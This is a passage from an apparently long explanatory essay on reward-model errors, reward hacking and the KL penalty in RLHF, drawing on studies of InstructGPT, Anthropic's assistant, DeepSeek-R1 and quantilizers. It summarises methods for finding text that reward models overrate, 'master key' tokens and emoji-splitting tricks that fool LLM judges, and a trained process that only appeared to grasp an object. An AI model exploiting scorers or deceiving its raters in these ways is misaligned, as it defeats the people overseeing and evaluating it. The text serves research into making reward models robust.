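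Finally, most of the continuations need to have scored close to the average of 8.0. This is plausible because the other policy could settle on the best string it found, and it did no better than 8.0. A few very high scores therefore probably did not pull up the average.

If these assumptions hold, the classifier gave high scores to about 10¹³ nonsense strings. There may have been more, because training did not reward the policy for spreading its output beyond the target. These strings make up only about one in 10¹⁰⁰ of all possible strings, so a test on random tokens would never find any of them. Labelers could not correct that many strings one at a time, so labels would help only if lowering the score of one string also lowered the scores of similar strings.

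The estimate applies only to this classifier of product reviews, not to reward models trained on people's comparisons.

### Accurate on average

Reward models trained on comparisons can be very good at judging ordinary text. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their final reward models scored the edited versions higher. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 79.4% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8%. Other people, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The paper's appendix gives slightly higher averages for all three.

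The researchers also built pairs of texts in which they intended one to be better. The table shows how often each reward model scored that text higher.

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in random order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Same title twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
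| Human-written summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Human-written summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

Both models nearly always detected reversed roles, which requires more than counting familiar words. They did much worse on some cruder faults. The larger model gave a repeated title the higher score in about 42% of cases, and the smaller one in 15%. The smaller model also scored the summary with the added question higher about two times in three, although the test used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Both models also tended to score longer summaries higher. When an improvement made a summary shorter, the larger model gave it the higher score 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

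An earlier reward model from the same project failed under heavy optimization, when its scores came to run opposite to people's preferences. It had learned from about 47,000 comparisons. Roughly a fifth of these included summaries from policies optimized for a learned score, but none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from its starting model. The garbled summaries came from a policy at 250 nats, far outside this range, which supports the explanation that the reward model had not been trained on such text. However, the published edit tests were run on the final reward models, not on the earlier one that failed.

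A reward model can do well on such tests and still fail under optimization, because the tests measure average accuracy, while the result of optimization depends on the worst errors it can reach. Suppose the reward model overrates one in 100,000 of a policy's texts by enough to place it above every sound text. A test on 1,000 pairs has only about a 2% chance of including such a text, but a program that draws 100,000 texts and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick one 63% of the time.

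### When the score is right about the labels

The summarizers of 2019, trained with a KL penalty, wrote fluent English but failed by mostly copying. According to Ziegler and colleagues, they copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. A reward model that gave copied sentences high scores therefore predicted the labels correctly.

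Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each data set and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model in each case. They had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

But accuracy doesn't fully explain why labelers preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences because this was a quick check. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time. This gap is consistent with a shared shortcut, but the margins of error are large enough that it could be chance.

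Labelers may have had better reason to favor copied text on news articles. Stiennon and colleagues later examined 20 comparisons in which their labelers rated an article's first three sentences far above the human-written summary. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. But on Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly in the later project, although labelers had strongly favored it a year earlier.

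The 2020 researchers trained their labelers much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. When choosing between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The larger 2020 policy also copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from, as measured by shared pairs of words. Better labels probably helped, but the supervised starting point may have too. In 2019, training a supervised summarizer with the same human feedback reduced whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news.

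Training against a reward model that predicted every label perfectly would have produced the same summaries, so neither arbitrary scores nor an adversarial region explains the copying.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

Researchers can also look for errors by searching for the texts that a reward model scores highest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain up to about 256,000 tokens, including pieces of words, emoji and fragments of computer code.

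In the two models whose rankings the paper discusses most closely, the top answers were mostly sensible. If scores for strange text were arbitrary, many of these fragments should have ranked near the top too. The smallest model gave its highest score, 4.6, to the token "LOVE", while its average token score was −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Another model ranked "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to code fragments, although the fragment ".life" came sixth.

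There are too many longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues adapted a search method designed for attacking chatbots. It starts with a string, such as a row of x's, and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the same question and the smallest model, it found "LOVE" with two asterisks on each side, which scored 9.0. The asterisks, which mark bold type in many chatbots' replies, added about 4.5 points, or three standard deviations. When the researchers dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, the search produced a string ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.7.

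A search for low scores in the same model found strings of code fragments that scored about −17. The model gave very high scores to nonsense made of warm words and friendly formatting, and very low scores to nonsense made of code. These errors resemble the systematic errors of 2019, but they occur in a reward model for chatbots. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores, so the search does not show that a policy would learn to write such strings. They also did not retrain the reward models.

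They also compared how the models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. From the correlations they report, two reward models ordered a given pair of items the same way about 78% of the time on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Reward models can therefore do well on the same benchmark but make different mistakes, as the untrained reading predicts.

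Many models shared some mistakes, though. Visitors to a ranking website placed "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked the phrase 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training data for harmlessness mention such groups mostly in rejected answers. These words are familiar, so the likely cause is misleading training data rather than too little data.

### Training a policy to find errors

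The most direct test of the adversarial reading comes from Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy whose only purpose was to find text that one reward model overrates. Its reward was

R(x,y) = r₁(x,y) − λ r₂(x,y)

Here r₁ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and r₂ is the score from a second reward model used as a check. The policy received this reward only if r₁ was above the average for the original language model's answers to the same prompt, and otherwise received a much lower one. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, a text that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the check receives 31 points, while one that scores 2 and 1 receives −8. The reward as printed contains no KL penalty.

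In a first experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" scores. The target and the check each had 8 billion parameters and had trained on the same comparisons in a different order. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored above average on the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the true score. The attacking policy succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and 100% of the test prompts. A policy trained in the ordinary way on the target's score, for three times the training length that gave the best results, succeeded on 3% of training prompts and 1% of test prompts. It often produced good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

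How reliably optimization finds an adversarial region depends on how the optimization is done. A search designed to find bad text with high scores almost always found some, but training a policy in the usual way for a limited time seldom did.

The training of the two small reward models differed only in the order of the data. The size of their disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on the original model's answers (−0.05), but on the attacking policy's answers the correlation was −0.70, so larger disagreement went with worse text. The training comparisons evidently did not determine the scores of the attacking policy's answers, which is consistent with the untrained reading. Because the attack selected for disagreement, it could not reveal errors that both models shared.

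Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced each answer. The table shows how often they disagreed with the reward model about which answer was better.

| Reward model | Parameters | Attacking policy | Ordinary training, continued too long | Fault in high-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
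| Skywork Gemma | 27 billion | 100% | 20% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron | 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 79% | 18% | No punctuation |

These faults are not equally serious, since an answer without punctuation may still be useful. They also seem specific to each model. Attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

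### Retraining on the errors

Bukharin and colleagues next tried to remove the weakness. They paired about 1,000 of the attacking policy's answers with better answers from the original model, added these pairs to the training data as comparisons without human labeling, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new reward model and repeated the procedure. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

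In ordinary training with the retrained reward models, policies also kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps. Their best result was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was a later decline. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

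The repair has important limits. Bukharin and colleagues retrained their own reward models with 8 billion parameters, but not the three large ones they had attacked. They also tested the repair with the same kind of attack that had supplied the training examples. They acknowledge that their method can miss an answer that all the reward models overrate.

Similar weaknesses occur when a general language model acts as a judge, for instance by deciding whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how often judges accepted trivial answers, which it calls "master keys", as correct. These judges were more accurate than a rule-based checker on ordinary benchmark answers, so average accuracy is again a poor guide to the worst errors.

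The paper also introduces newly trained judges and reports that they resist the master keys. The 32-billion-parameter version reached accuracies of 95.15% and 86.80% on public benchmarks, higher than GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, so resisting this trick did not require sacrificing accuracy. Other tricks may require different training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes one that puts emoji inside words, which splits them into unusual tokens and makes harmful content harder for a judge to recognize. In another, an attacker uses optimization to find text that manipulates a judge and inserts it into an answer.

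### Do fresh labels and larger models close the gaps?

One could reasonably object that all this evidence comes from early reward models, which were small and had few labels. The work on summaries supports this objection. After training policies against the earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 12,000 comparisons that included those policies' summaries. The final reward models also learned from these comparisons, and they predicted labelers' preferences much better than chance on text from a policy trained against one of them. On summaries from the larger final policy, which was 14 nats from its starting model, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 62.3% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other 60.4% of the time, plus or minus 6 points.

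More data and larger models also raised average accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. If these rates continued, gaining five more points would take about 23 times as many comparisons or a model about seven times as large. In experiments with simulated labels, Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models allow more optimization before quality falls.

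But size does not help with every error. The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' final models was worse at rejecting a repeated title. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a weakness that is more pronounced in larger judges, which tend to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the given answer. The attack on the model with 340 billion parameters succeeded 79% of the time, less often than on the smaller models, but the three models differed in too many other ways for this to be a test of size.

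Fresh labels have also had mixed results. In Gwern's music project, each round of ratings removed one bad tune, and the policy found another in the next run. Bukharin and colleagues needed only two rounds to defeat their attack. This could be because Gwern had a small model and one labeler, while Bukharin and colleagues could add about 1,000 failures without labeling them and stopped when one method of attack failed. When a policy keeps finding new errors for 23 rounds, that is evidence that the reward model misjudges a large region of outputs. The failure of one attack after two rounds is weaker evidence that no such region remains.

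Ziegler and colleagues also tried training the reward model and the policy as a single network. They hoped that what the network learned as a policy would make its reward scores harder to exploit. They could not make this work because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but two million training samples for the policy, and repeating the labels often enough to balance the two led to overfitting.

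### Must every reward model have an adversarial region?

None of these experiments shows that every reward model must be exploitable. Kwa and colleagues' search of an open reward model, for example, found only a small error. The experiments cover one sentiment classifier, a few dozen reward models and judges, and particular search methods. Researchers are also more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails.

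A scorer could avoid giving gibberish high scores by giving its lowest score to any text to which the reference model assigns a sufficiently low probability. But it would also reject good but unusual text, and it could still overrate fluent text that is false or unhelpful. High-scoring gibberish is therefore not logically necessary, but it may be hard to avoid in a reward model that is trained on a limited set of comparisons and must score text unlike any of them.

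Failing to find gibberish that a reward model scores highly doesn't prove that none exists. Such text may make up so small a share of all strings that only a search following the right path would reach it. To rule it out, researchers would need an upper limit on the score of every bad text, which they can't get by testing more examples.

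## How widely was the penalty adopted, and is it needed when answers can be checked?

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of training a general assistant with RLHF. Both used the KL penalty from the earlier experiments, but OpenAI's coefficient was 20 times Anthropic's, and the two groups differed on how much the penalty mattered.

### Two assistants in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows written instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of different models. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, and the reward model had 6 billion. The researchers subtracted a KL penalty at every token, with β set to 0.02, which they said was to reduce overoptimization of the reward model. The reference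 model was the model trained on the contractors' answers. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

The penalty did not preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. The table shows the largest models' results on two reading comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, and on French-to-English translation. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After example answers | After RL with the penalty | After RL with the penalty and pretraining text |
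|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

For the results in the last column, Ouyang and colleagues mixed GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning, so each update also made ordinary text more probable. Paulus and colleagues had done something similar in 2017 by adding the prediction loss on human-written summaries to the training objective. Mixing in the original data restored most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation but little on DROP, where training on example answers had caused most of the decline.

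In the appendices to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers tested whether a stronger penalty could also restore the lost abilities. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained without pretraining text, took the original GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. Even then, the penalty did not fully restore the abilities, and the learned score fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty directly compares the two models only on the training prompts and the text the policy writes.

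The penalty was still useful when training also included pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings of models trained this way were poor when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0 or 2 and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training policies of up to 52 billion parameters with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty seldom took more than 0.1 points off the reward. On the paper's scale, people would be expected to prefer a reply that scores 0.1 points higher 52.5% of the time. The researchers write that the penalty probably had a very minor effect during most of the training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

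Another of their measurements helps explain why the penalty had so little effect. The learned score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They reason that a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the divergence grows with the square of that size. If the score rose by 0.3√KL (an invented figure), the penalized reward, 0.3√KL − β KL, would peak at 56 nats with a β of 0.02, but at 22,500 nats with Anthropic's β of 0.001. Training with Anthropic's coefficient would then end long before the divergence reached that peak.

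This makes it hard to argue that readable text depends on the penalty. Anthropic's policies moved up to 100 nats and still wrote usable replies, so something else must have kept them readable. It may have been PPO's limit on each update, a large reward model, or stopping training in time. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, in which quality rose before it fell, are consistent with this. But the remark is tentative, and OpenAI's ratings at a β of 0 contradict it for at least one setup. Reward model size may explain some of the disagreement, since larger reward models tolerate more optimization, and Anthropic's had up to 52 billion parameters while OpenAI's had 6 billion.

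Anthropic's policies exploited their reward models. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained separate reward models on each half, and trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed at first, but the score from the model not used in training the policy later fell below the other. Earlier in the project, many policies had also learned to give the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Such advice is fluent and fairly probable under a language model, so even a much stronger KL penalty might not have prevented it.

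The researchers addressed these problems mainly by changing the data. They trained on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness. For about five weeks, they also collected comparisons of the latest policies' replies and retrained the reward models roughly weekly. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy whose reward model was trained partly on such newer comparisons.

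### Rewards that a program can check

If the penalty is useful mainly because it protects a learned scorer, it should matter less when the reward is verifiable. A program can compare a final answer with a known solution, or run code against tests, and strange wording will not make a wrong answer pass. This applies to fixed rules, but a language model acting as the checker can be fooled by short, meaningless strings.

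*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large experiment of this kind. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text, with no separate training on example answers. Its reward depended on whether its answer was correct and whether it placed its reasoning, followed by the answer, between the required markers, both checked by rules. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

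DeepSeek kept a KL penalty but made it weak. It set the coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the run used 26 reference models. The researchers explain that a policy may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, so they updated the reference model to balance exploration against stability.

The formula for the best penalized policy shows how much replacing the reference model loosens the penalty. One round of training to the optimum multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β), before normalizing. If the resulting policy becomes the new reference model, a second round multiplies by the same factor, giving exp(2r/β). After k rounds, the policy is the same as if it had been trained for one round with a coefficient of β/k. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in 400 steps, but replacing the reference model still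 loosens the penalty.

DeepSeek put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, because subtracting it from the reward penalizes the total divergence over a reply, which may discourage long replies. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens accumulates 10 nats and one of 10,000 tokens accumulates 100. Discouraging long replies was a concern because the model's accuracy improved as it wrote longer solutions.

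The researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining them would take more computing power and complicate the procedure. They did use neural reward models for general requests, which no rule can grade. The second model, DeepSeek-R1, trained on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. In one run plotted in the paper, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems from the website Codeforces fell.

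DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps against rules but limited training against learned scorers to 400. This supports the prediction that learned scorers, rather than rules, need protection. But DeepSeek protected them by stopping early, because the weak penalty evidently wasn't enough.

### Training without the penalty

Other researchers removed the penalty from training on verifiable rewards. The training objective in *DAPO* (2025) has no KL term. It limits how much each update can change a token's probability, and it uses only questions for which some of the policy's sampled answers are right and some are wrong. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long solutions, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prints DAPO's objective with a KL penalty, but the original paper's formula has none.

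Not every method followed this practice. According to the same survey, the Kimi team's method added a KL penalty in 2025, and another method, REINFORCE++, subtracted one from the reward at each token.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) compared different KL coefficients on models with 150 million parameters, pretrained on mixtures of mathematical text and then trained further with PPO. For every mixture, a coefficient of 0 performed about as well as the paper's default of 0.001. If that also holds for much larger models, DeepSeek's decision to keep a coefficient of 0.001 and DAPO's decision to drop the penalty may have made little difference.

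A stronger KL penalty can still affect accuracy when a program checks the answers. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with a coefficient of 0.05, applying the penalty through the reward gave better results than adding the usual KL estimate to the loss.

Some newer methods use a KL term that, like PPO's limit, restrains each step but doesn't tie the policy to the pretrained model. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) tests one that compares the policy with the version that generated the current samples. In all six of the paper's experiments, this plain KL term did worse than the paper's own method, which adjusts the restraint on each token according to how much better or worse than average the outcome was.

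### What happened to the text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and that its response to the user after the reasoning gave only the final answer. This is a much milder failure than the 2019 gibberish. The reasoning still led to correct answers, and the policy came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start of training.

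For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples. Annotators rewrote some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it similarly, and people checked the results. During reinforcement learning, the researchers then added a language consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

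They tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the readable examples. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but remained stable with it. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same in both runs, while accuracy on coding was slightly lower with the reward.

The measure covers only one part of readability. A passage that repeated a single English word would count as perfectly consistent, more so than a clear explanation that quoted a Chinese term. The paper's broader statements about poor readability are based on the researchers' own descriptions of the text rather than reader ratings.

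Such odd reasoning has at least three possible explanations. It could be left over from pretraining, it could help the model reach correct answers, or it could spread simply because the reward doesn't discourage it.

DeepSeek favors the first explanation for the language mixing, because the base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes reasons in English when a user writes in a third language, which is consistent with that explanation. But a tendency the base model already had doesn't explain why language consistency declined during reinforcement learning.

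The small loss on coding is some evidence that mixing languages is useful. A policy might express an idea more briefly or precisely in another language, in which case a rule against switching would reduce its accuracy. But mathematics showed no comparable loss, and the test involved one small model. Training on the readable examples coincided with a much larger drop, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9% on the AIME to 59.0% for an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers attribute this drop to the small number of examples, and the final model reached 79.8%, so readable reasoning evidently did not prevent high accuracy.

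The test best supports the explanation that there was no pressure for readability, since a modest reward for consistency was enough to stop the decline, with little or no downside. This explanation is also compatible with the other two, because a pretrained habit or a slightly useful shortcut can spread more easily when nothing in the reward opposes it.

### Why wording can drift when no scorer is fooled

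A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a clear proof, a proof in two languages and a page of nonsense, as long as each ends with the right number. The checker is working as intended, since it was not designed to judge wording. The 2017 summarization model trained on ROUGE failed for a similar reason, although ROUGE scored the broken text higher than readable text, while an answer checker scores both the same if the answer is right.

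With the penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's relative odds among correct solutions, because they all earn the same reward. If the reference model wrote 99 of every 100 correct solutions in one language, the best policy would too. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, regardless of its wording. The wording then depends on chance differences between samples during training and on whatever makes a correct answer slightly easier to reach.

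In this exact sense, the penalty fills in what the reward leaves out. In theory any positive β is enough, but a small one is easily outweighed. If accuracy counts from 0 to 1 and β is 0.001, an improvement of one percentage point in accuracy is worth 10 nats of divergence. That is enough to turn something the reference model does once in 22,000 samples into a constant habit. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so the exchange rate in DeepSeek's runs would have varied from question to question.)

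Replacing the reference model weakens the effect further. Suppose the original model mixes languages in 1% of its solutions, and the policy now mixes them in 50%. If each kind of solution otherwise keeps its original proportions, the policy's divergence from the original model is 1.6 nats. If the program had adopted a new reference model when the share was 10%, the divergence would be 0.5 nats. When the program replaces the reference model again, the divergence falls to zero, and the penalty then discourages a return to the original wording as much as further change.

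DeepSeek-R1-Zero's text mixed languages and became hard to read even though the run had a KL penalty. That is only weak evidence against this account of the penalty, because the penalty was small and was measured against a reference model that was updated during training.

*Echo Chamber* provides more direct support. Its models had learned several styles of solution in pretraining, including the computer code found in a data set called TinyGSM. During reinforcement learning with no penalty or a coefficient of 0.001, they converged on that style. Only a high coefficient prevented this. The result concerns the style of small models' solutions, not whether people can read them, but it fits the idea that a sufficiently strong penalty preserves features that the reward doesn't measure.

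The penalty helps preserve the reference model's habits, which depend on its training. InstructGPT's reference model had learned from answers that contractors wrote for people to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's first reference model had learned from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. This text included much worked reasoning, but DeepSeek had not yet trained the model on examples chosen for readability. A stronger penalty could have kept the policy closer to that model's habits, but DeepSeek still had to teach the policy clear reasoning with examples and reward it for staying in one language.

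## What does relying on the penalty concede?

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for using the KL penalty. It works as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and in the style tasks it supplied the coherence and topicality that the researchers had not asked labelers to judge. We can see what each reason implies about the score by supposing that the reward model predicted people's judgments perfectly.

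With a perfect reward model, researchers would still want the penalty's entropy bonus, because a policy that maximizes even a perfect score writes only the best text. They would no longer need the penalty to keep the policy within the range where scores are valid, because the scores would be valid everywhere. Only this use of the penalty implies a defect in the reward model. Whether they would still need help with coherence depends on what they had asked people to judge. Happy nonsense could score highly if the model perfectly predicted how happy a text sounds, but not if it perfectly predicted overall quality.

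Critics can use these admissions to argue that the penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place and that part of the policy's good behavior comes from imitation. They can also argue that the penalty blocks improvements along with exploits, and that it protects only while optimization is limited.

### Errors that stay in the reward model

The KL penalty does not repair the reward model. The penalized reward subtracts the penalty from the model's score r without altering r, so any bad text the model overrates stays overrated. Experiments such as Bukharin and colleagues' attacks indicate that such texts exist. Another search for high scores, such as a run with a smaller β or a policy trained to attack the reward model, could still find them.

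Researchers could try to repair the reward model separately, by collecting fresh labels during training. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI grants that fresh labels should correct an exploit fairly easily if people recognize it and respond in time. But it adds that the policy may find exploits faster than people can label them, or may learn to fool the people. In the essay's example of fooling people, a training process learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

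The essay also claims that reward models retrained in this way still give gibberish high scores, so a KL penalty is necessary. That was true of Gwern's music project, but the claim is too general, because Anthropic also retrained its reward models and suspected that it needed no penalty.

To make fresh labels more effective, the essay suggests occasionally resetting the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it with the latest reward model. The reward model can then miss an exploit the first time, as long as the same exploit doesn't keep working. A large difference between the policies from the two runs may also reveal an exploit.

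The penalty can make relabeling less effective. Labelers correct only the reward model's errors that they see, and the penalty keeps the policy from writing many of the texts that would expose errors. Without any penalty, though, labelers might have to choose between two strings of gibberish, which would teach the reward model little.

A more general defense is that every estimate from limited data needs regularization, a pull toward some default that keeps the estimate from fitting noise. On this view, relying on the KL penalty concedes no more than routinely adding a penalty to a regression. The comparison is only partly apt, because a regression penalty acts on the estimate itself and its influence normally fades as data accumulate. The KL penalty acts on the policy after the estimate is finished, and a fixed β has the same weight however many labels the reward model was trained on. The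 penalty is also no stronger when the reward model extrapolated a score than when it learned from thousands of similar comparisons, unless the unfamiliar text is also improbable under the reference model.

### Good behavior by imitation

If the score doesn't measure some quality, and the policy's text has that quality only while the penalty is on, then the quality comes from the reference model. Both conditions held for coherence in the 2019 experiment with the product-review classifier. More generally, the best penalized policy gives texts with equal scores the same relative odds as the reference model does, so it keeps the reference model's habits, good or bad, wherever they don't affect the score.

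Jessica Taylor made this dependence explicit in a proposal for "quantilizers", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for instance the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best-scoring 10%. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

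E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = E_D[c]/q

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01. The bound holds even if nobody can specify the cost, which is useful when the score leaves something out.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from D is log(1/q), so a q of about 1/22,000 corresponds to 10 nats. At the same divergence, a quantilizer protects against rare text much better than a KL limit does. In the earlier invented example, a policy limited to 10 nats could write gibberish about 7% of the time, while the quantilizer would write it less than once in 10⁶⁰ texts. A KL limit applies to the average log ratio, so a policy can stay within it while greatly raising the probability of a few texts. This is also how a KL limit fails when errors are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer limits the ratio for every text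 to 1/q. Best-of-n sampling limits it to n, because a text has to be among the n samples to be chosen.

Neither method helps much with harm that the trusted distribution often produces. If the reference model writes something harmful once in 10,000 texts, a 0.1-quantilizer may write it once in 1,000, and at a q of 1/22,000 the bound allows it every time. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition weakens the bound quickly. If a program chose each of 24 tokens from the better-scoring half of the distribution, a text could become 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as likely.

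Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when the guarantee applies. He treats true performance as the score plus an unknown remainder. If the remainder is never positive and averages at least −k under the human demonstrations, a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If the remainder can be large in either direction, there is no guarantee. Suppose 1% of demonstrations do 1,000 points of unscored harm and another 1% do 1,000 points of unscored good. The average remainder is zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer might choose only from the harmful 1%.

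Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with scores that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers had better true performance than the ordinary agents on all three tasks. But they did substantially better than imitation of the demonstrations only at making a simulated robot hop, and only with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee, so staying close to people evidently helped more there than the extra score.

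### Is the penalty part of the goal?

Korbak and colleagues would not call reliance on the reference model a concession. They argue that training with a KL penalty is Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution on evidence to produce a posterior. The reference model ρ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the best penalized policy is the posterior. As *Agentic Monte Carlo* notes, the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference, a general technique for approximating posteriors.

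One of their examples is a chatbot that must never curse. A natural goal is to remove every cursing reply from the original model and keep the other replies in their original proportions. The designer also wants those proportions kept, so it would be odd to describe keeping them as a patch for a faulty rule against cursing.

They also note that reinforcement learning without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while generative distributional control, which fits a language model to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to penalized training. They conclude that RLHF succeeds by approaching a sensible target distribution rather than by maximizing reward.

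The identity is exact, and it shows that the penalty is more than a patch, because it explains why researchers would want an entropy bonus and a reference model even with a perfect score. It does much less to address the admission that scores are valid only within a certain range. A Bayesian update on bad evidence gives a bad posterior, and in the invented example the posterior at a β of 0.03 was almost entirely gibberish. Korbak and colleagues write that language models can exploit adversarial examples in reward models, and that their account so far gives limited guidance on choosing training settings.

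According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes the update modest, while weakening the penalty moves toward treating the evidence as absolute truth. A researcher who raises β because they distrust the reward model is therefore giving its evidence less weight. This is reasonable in Bayesian terms, but it still concedes that the evidence is unreliable.

The posterior also describes only the policy that training converges to. Anthropic's runs ended long before the penalty could balance the reward, so the posterior for their β is a poor guide to the policies they produced.

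### Close to the model, far from the people

The Bayesian reading takes the reference model as a given prior, but researchers trust that model only because it imitates people, and it imitates them imperfectly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to such an imitator and still do things the imitated people would never do.

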